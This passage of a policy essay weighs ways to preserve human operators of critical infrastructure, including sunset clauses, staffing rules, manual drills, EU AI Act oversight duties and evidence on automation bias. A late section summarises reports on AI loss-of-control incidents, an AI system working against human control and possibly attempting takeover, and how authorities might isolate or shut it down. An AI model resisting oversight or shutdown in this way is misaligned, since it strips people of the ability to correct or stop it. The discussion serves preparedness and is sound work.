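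The record from COVID-19 gives firms some reason to doubt expiry dates. The legal scholar Chrystie Swiney reviewed the emergency orders of nearly 60 democracies in *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (Good Authority, 2020). Over 90% of the countries had set an expiry date, usually between 15 days and three months away, but virtually all of them had extended their orders by June 2020, including New Zealand, which had done so at least seven times. The virus was still spreading, so these early extensions do not show that the expiry clauses failed. According to the *Emergency Powers Dataset* (Lex-Atlas: Covid-19, 2023), most emergency declarations and a large majority of special COVID-19 statutes had automatic expiry terms, but these counts do not show what happened to each measure.

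According to PeaceRep's *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses*, most provisions of Britain's Coronavirus Act were to expire after two years, with a possible six-month extension and a parliamentary review every six months. Most of the temporary powers had lapsed by March 2022, including the power to detain people who might be infectious. But the government extended the provisions that let courts hear more cases by video, and Parliament passed a permanent version that year. Video hearings may well deserve to stay. But a staffing waiver could also outlast its expiry date, because, like video hearings and unlike detention, it changes how an institution works and few members of the public will campaign to end it.

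The economist Robert Higgs offers the best-known account of why emergency measures last. His publisher, the Independent Institute, summarises *Crisis and Leviathan* as arguing that American governments gave up many of their emergency powers after crises, but never all of them. After the Second World War, officials quickly dismantled much of the machinery of economic control, but an effective income tax and a new public tolerance of intervention remained. Higgs calls this the ratchet effect. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, also published by the Institute, he emphasises the role of people, such as the lawyers and academics who acquired a taste for power in wartime service and kept it. Something similar could happen in a power station. A manager who has run it for a year with half the usual crew will still know that this is possible after the emergency rules expire.

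Tyler Cowen, another economist, objects that most of the growth in government would probably have happened anyway. Econlib (2014) quotes his example of Sweden, which avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. Higgs replies that his critics look only at spending, and that a historical hypothesis need not fit every country. He is right that spending is a very incomplete measure. But he also holds that no statistician could extract the most important legacies from the data, which makes the ratchet hard to test, and more useful as a list of things to guard against than as a forecast.

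Legislators can defeat a sunset clause by renewing the emergency measure out of habit, as Israel has done with the state of emergency it declared in 1948. They can also copy the measure into ordinary law, as France did in 2017 with several police powers from its two-year state of emergency. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* contrasts both countries with Germany, whose constitution defines four kinds of emergency, each of which has its own conditions and requires legislative approval.

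Even if a staffing waiver expires on time, the staff may already have left. To prevent this, the waiver would have to require the employer to keep enough qualified people on the payroll or on call, and to leave the manual controls in place, until it expires. The exemptions for American nuclear plants came close to this, since they ended on set dates and let the existing staff work longer instead of replacing them.

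The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* describes reviews of emergency law as difficult but central to whether sunset clauses work. Auditors criticised the American nuclear regulator for counting completed inspections in 2020 without asking what inspectors had missed. A review before renewal could measure how many faults people found, how quickly they responded and how many were still qualified to work by hand, then compare the results with figures from before the emergency. The employer would supply the data, and somebody with no stake in renewal would check them. Sunset clauses are the cheapest of the five policies because they require little more than officials' time. If a clause is due to expire while staff are still ill, a short renewal would deal with that.

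### Minimum staffing rules

A minimum staffing rule prevents employers from cutting staff below a set level. California has limited the number of patients per hospital nurse since 2004. Linda Aiken and colleagues reported in 2010 that nurses on California's medical and surgical wards cared for about two fewer patients each than nurses in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and that hospitals with lighter workloads had fewer deaths. The states differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap in workloads.

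The rule also survived an emergency. In December 2020, when its hospitals were full, California offered fast waivers that let an intensive-care nurse look after three patients instead of two. The state began phasing out the waivers in February 2021. Nurses were an easy case, though, because no machine had taken over their work in the meantime.

American railways employed firemen to tend the boilers of steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives did not need them, but from 1937 union agreements kept firemen on most diesel trains. The unions argued that a second person kept a lookout. In 1963 an arbitration board let the railways phase out about 90% of these posts in freight and yard service. By then, many people saw the fireman as a symbol of waste. A rule that only sets the number of workers can preserve a job after its purpose has gone, which makes the rule easier to attack where the purpose remains.

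Requiring a minimum number of staff is also expensive. Filling one post day and night takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs $80,000 a year, the post costs about $400,000 a year. A rule could instead specify what people must be able to do, for example that someone qualified can reach any substation within an hour and operate it by hand. The employer would have a reason to find the cheapest arrangement that meets the rule, and an inspector could test whether it works.

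The most serious objection to keeping people in place is that it may kill them. Congressional investigators found that at least 59,000 workers at five of the largest American meat companies caught COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic, and 269 died. New York's grid company could protect 37 volunteers by housing them at work, but nobody could have done that for all the workers at a meat plant. And a rule that kept Ukrainian drivers in their pickups would have been indefensible.

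However, a rule can protect a role without dictating where the person works. During an epidemic, a regulator could let operators work remotely but still require one for each machine, as the port contract does for new yard cranes at busy times. Remote operators could see and repair less than they could on site, so this permission should expire too. Where remote work is impossible and the danger on site is grave, removing people is the right decision, and restoring their roles afterward depends on the sunset clause.

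### Practising the manual fallback

A third policy would require staff to run the system by hand at set intervals and show how much service they can restore, and how quickly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with eight others from seven countries, warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss whatever the AI misses and lose the skill to run equipment without it. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, advises infrastructure operators to preserve older or manual ways of working. He argues that if engineers redesign a system so that nothing works without AI, a failure will be extremely difficult to fix. Neither document is binding, and the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act funded only a study.

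An organisation can bring back a skill it has stopped teaching, as the United States Navy did with navigation by the stars. Its academy dropped the subject in the 2000s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It started teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The gap was only about a decade, so older officers could still teach the subject. The estimates in the section on cyberattacks suggest that the skill would have been much harder to bring back after a second decade.

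Practice takes less labour than permanent staffing. If 40 operators each spend one day a quarter working by hand, the employer loses 160 working days a year, less than one full-time job. Lost output may cost more. Practice can also be dangerous. British accident investigators reported in 2001 that accidents with lifeboats, mostly during drills and tests, had killed 12 merchant seafarers in ten years, about one in six deaths on the ships they covered. Staff can avoid much of this risk by rehearsing the most hazardous steps on a simulator and running one unit by hand at a time.

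Employers that choose the date and crew for a drill tend to pick a quiet day and their best people, so the result is weak evidence of how well their staff would cope on a stormy night. A regulator could choose both at short notice. It should also require the crew to work without the computers that a real failure would disable, because a test of a second control room doesn't show whether the crew can operate the system by hand.

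One objection to spending on people and fallbacks is that firms and states that do it will lose to those that don't. Jackson answers that competitors should care about the net benefit of AI after paying for accidents, so a slightly more resilient latecomer can overtake the leader. Suppose AI brings each of two countries 100 a year, accidents cost the leader 90, and better preparation reduces the latecomer's accident costs by 5%. The leader gains 10 a year and the latecomer 14.5. If the leader started three years earlier, the latecomer catches up in just under seven years. But if accidents cost the leader only 10 a year, catching up with the same 5% advantage takes 540 years. The argument therefore works only if accidents consume most of the benefits of AI, and nobody knows whether they will.

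Firms also have weaker reasons to prepare than this calculation suggests, because others bear part of the damage. Jackson compares this to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when companies hesitated to protect themselves because a less careful company connected to them could still bring them down. If a rule makes every firm in an industry prepare, those that do so are no longer at a disadvantage to domestic rivals, though they may still be at a disadvantage to foreign ones. This is a smaller problem for many critical systems, because they face little competition. An electricity distributor has no rival with wires to the same houses, and a regulator can let it recover the cost of trained crews by charging customers a few cents each. The problem is more serious for ports and freight companies, which do have competitors, and most serious for armies.

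### Paying firms to keep their staff

Germany's short-time work scheme partly replaces the pay employees lose when their hours are cut, which makes it cheaper for firms to keep staff in a downturn. In the cost model's main example, a state subsidy of 1.2 a year for two years, or 12% of the workers' ordinary wages, would be enough to stop the firm from switching to machines.

Germany's short-time work scheme clearly saves some jobs. At its peak in 2009, it covered about 1.4 million workers. Alexander Hijzen and Danielle Venn of the OECD estimated that it had saved a little over 200,000 jobs, while Almut Balleer and colleagues put the figure at over 400,000. On these estimates, the state supported between three and seven workers for each job it saved. Balleer and colleagues attributed the saved jobs to the scheme's permanent rules, which firms already know and can use to keep staff from the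 first week of a crisis. They found no detectable effect from the extra discretionary measures that politicians added during the crisis.

Employers collect some job-retention subsidies for workers they would have kept anyway. Pierre Cahuc and colleagues found that French short-time work saved jobs only in firms whose revenue had fallen sharply. Other firms cut hours at public expense. Even so, the cost per job was low compared with other employment policies. David Autor and colleagues estimated that the American Paycheck Protection Program of 2020, which gave small firms forgivable loans with far less targeting, cost between about $170,000 and $257,000 for each job it preserved for a year.

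Short-time work also depends on the crisis being temporary. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied the Italian version after the 2008 crisis and found that it greatly increased employment while firms received the subsidy, but the gains disappeared when the subsidy ended because demand had not recovered. The same would probably happen if a crisis made a machine permanently cheaper than a worker. The subsidy would delay the switch, and the state would have to pay again in the next downturn.

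Short-time work is of limited use for critical systems because it supports people who have too little to do, such as toll collectors on an empty road. Grid operators, nurses and meat cutters had plenty to do in 2020, and they needed protection, cover for illness and sometimes better pay. Short-time work also keeps people employed without keeping them in practice. A government could require workers to spend some of their paid idle hours on manual training, which would cost little extra because it already pays for those hours.

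### The EU's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates the machine. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

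High-risk systems include safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows this slightly by excluding AI that firms use only for efficiency, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that picks the cheapest power station to run might or might not count as a safety component, and its maker will often be the first to decide.

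The duty in Article 14 does not apply directly to trains, aircraft and ships, which come under separate product laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group, so the duty does not apply directly to many factory robots either, although the European Commission can write similar requirements into the machinery rules.

The regulation also postponed the duty, so in December 2026 it binds nobody. The main dates are now as follows.

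| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and other uses that the Act lists as high-risk | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in regulated products such as lifts | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

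The last row matters most in an emergency. A private water company that installs a control system in November 2027 might never have to meet the requirements if it doesn't change the system's design. An emergency before the deadline could lead owners to install many such systems, and the exemption would then give them a reason not to redesign those systems. The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a fair reason to postpone the requirements but a weaker reason to exempt systems indefinitely.

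The EU AI Act has its own emergency waiver, which is better designed. Article 46 lets an authority allow a high-risk system into service before its certification is complete, for instance to protect lives or key infrastructure. The permission is temporary, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight.

Even when it applies, Article 14 will not set the number of people required. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point out that the Act does not forbid fully automated operation. They think full automation is right for some tasks, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, where no person could react in time. For restoring service after a failure, they would require a person to approve the system's action first. In a large crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits. This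 division is sensible, but it relies on the person who gives approval checking what the machine proposes.

### How well people check machines

Experiments suggest that people who must approve a machine's decisions often fail to catch its errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives none, even when better evidence is available. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid gave no alert about a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. At that rate, requiring a person to approve every decision would stop only about a third of the machine's errors.

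Professionals do better, but not as much better as one would hope. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time and very experienced ones 45%. The experimenters planted the wrong suggestions, so errors were more frequent than they would be with a good system. Rarer errors may be even harder to catch, since people have less reason to expect them.

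Adding a second person does not reliably reduce these errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, two-person crews made about as many as individuals did. Making people accountable for their accuracy helped more. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own judgement before seeing an AI's were less likely to go along with it, whether its advice was good or bad.

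*SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), discusses the difference between having a legal power and being able to use it. It argues that people may keep nominal authority over a system that acts faster than they can check it, and that organisations often leave it unclear who may order a return to manual work. It proposes judging safeguards by how long it takes to contain unsafe behaviour after it starts, including the time people spend interpreting an alarm and getting permission to act.

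European regulators could test compliance with Article 14 in much the same way, by planting a dangerous error in a simulation without warning the staff, then recording whether anyone noticed and how long they took to stop it. A company whose overseers usually failed would have to give them fewer machines to oversee, more practice or a slower system. Without such a test, a company could appear to comply by paying someone to press a button without checking the system.

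### Preparing to switch AI off

Epidemics, wars and shortages can cause emergencies that drive people out, but AI itself could also cause an emergency. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider cases in which human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous system. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers write procedures for escalating an alarm and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider compulsory reporting.

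In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) describes how authorities might respond to an AI system working against human control. They might isolate it first, then shut down networks and data centres, and in the worst case cut the power. For accidents, such as many AI systems competing for the same resource faster than people can intervene, he prefers circuit breakers that trip automatically, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Automatic shutdown is reasonable when seconds matter, but people still have to decide when it is safe to restart.

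Gruetzemacher's most useful point for human workers is that people must be able to survive an AI shutdown. An official who believes that cutting the power will also cut off food and medicine will hesitate, perhaps for too long. If crews can keep water, hospitals and food distribution going by hand, the official can act sooner. Manual fallback therefore not only shortens outages but also makes the threat to switch AI off believable. Gruetzemacher also suggests that this could deter an AI system from attempting to take control. That is much more speculative, since it assumes the system would weigh its chances cautiously.

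Jackson points out that firefighters are allowed to cut the power to a burning building, but it is less clear who has the authority to disconnect a data centre whose software is disrupting the local grid. Data centres also serve many customers at once, so he recommends building in ways to stop one customer's system without stopping them all.

Governments have started to rehearse for AI emergencies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI emergency. Such exercises can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to act, but they don't test whether a night crew still knows which valve to close, so a full rehearsal would have to include the crew.

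### Which roles to protect

Keeping everyone is neither affordable nor useful. The roles most worth protecting are those whose holders know enough to notice trouble and have the authority and means to stop or restore a system. The roles in the earlier cases differ widely in the knowledge, authority and means their holders have.

| Role | Can notice trouble | Can stop the system | Can restore service by hand |
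|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control-room operator | Yes, if the screens are accurate | Yes | Only by directing crews |
| Substation crew | Yes, at the site | Yes, at the site | Yes, if hand controls remain |
| Resident nuclear inspector | Yes | Only through the regulator | No |
| Supervisor of dozens of trucks | Often late | Yes | No |
| Warehouse picker | Little beyond the station | By refusing to work | Partly |
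| Toll collector | Some hazards on the road | No | Only the collection of tolls |

No single role is sufficient, so it makes sense to protect combinations of roles. Control-room operators need substation crews to make the repairs they order, and without an operator's guidance a crew may reconnect a line that overloads the next one. Inspectors must work for someone other than the plant's owner, but they don't need to know how to operate the plant or take part in running it. Policies should also protect people who understand the less visible parts of a system, such as the network specialists that American air traffic control was short of in November 2026.

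The number of operators and their independence matter as well as their skill, because a small group is easier to coerce and may also abuse its position. Training more people than the daily rota needs, and spreading them across several employers, would reduce both risks and provide cover in an epidemic. A personal licence that the employer cannot withdraw, and legal protection for anyone who stops a system in good faith, would make it easier for operators to use the authority that rules give them.

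By this standard, the toll collectors had a strong claim to the notice and retraining they had been promised, but a weak claim to permanent protection as a safeguard. The utility worker who can close a breaker by hand has a much stronger claim to that protection, as does the person who trains the next worker to do it. Both are easy to lose because on an ordinary day neither seems to do anything the automation couldn't.
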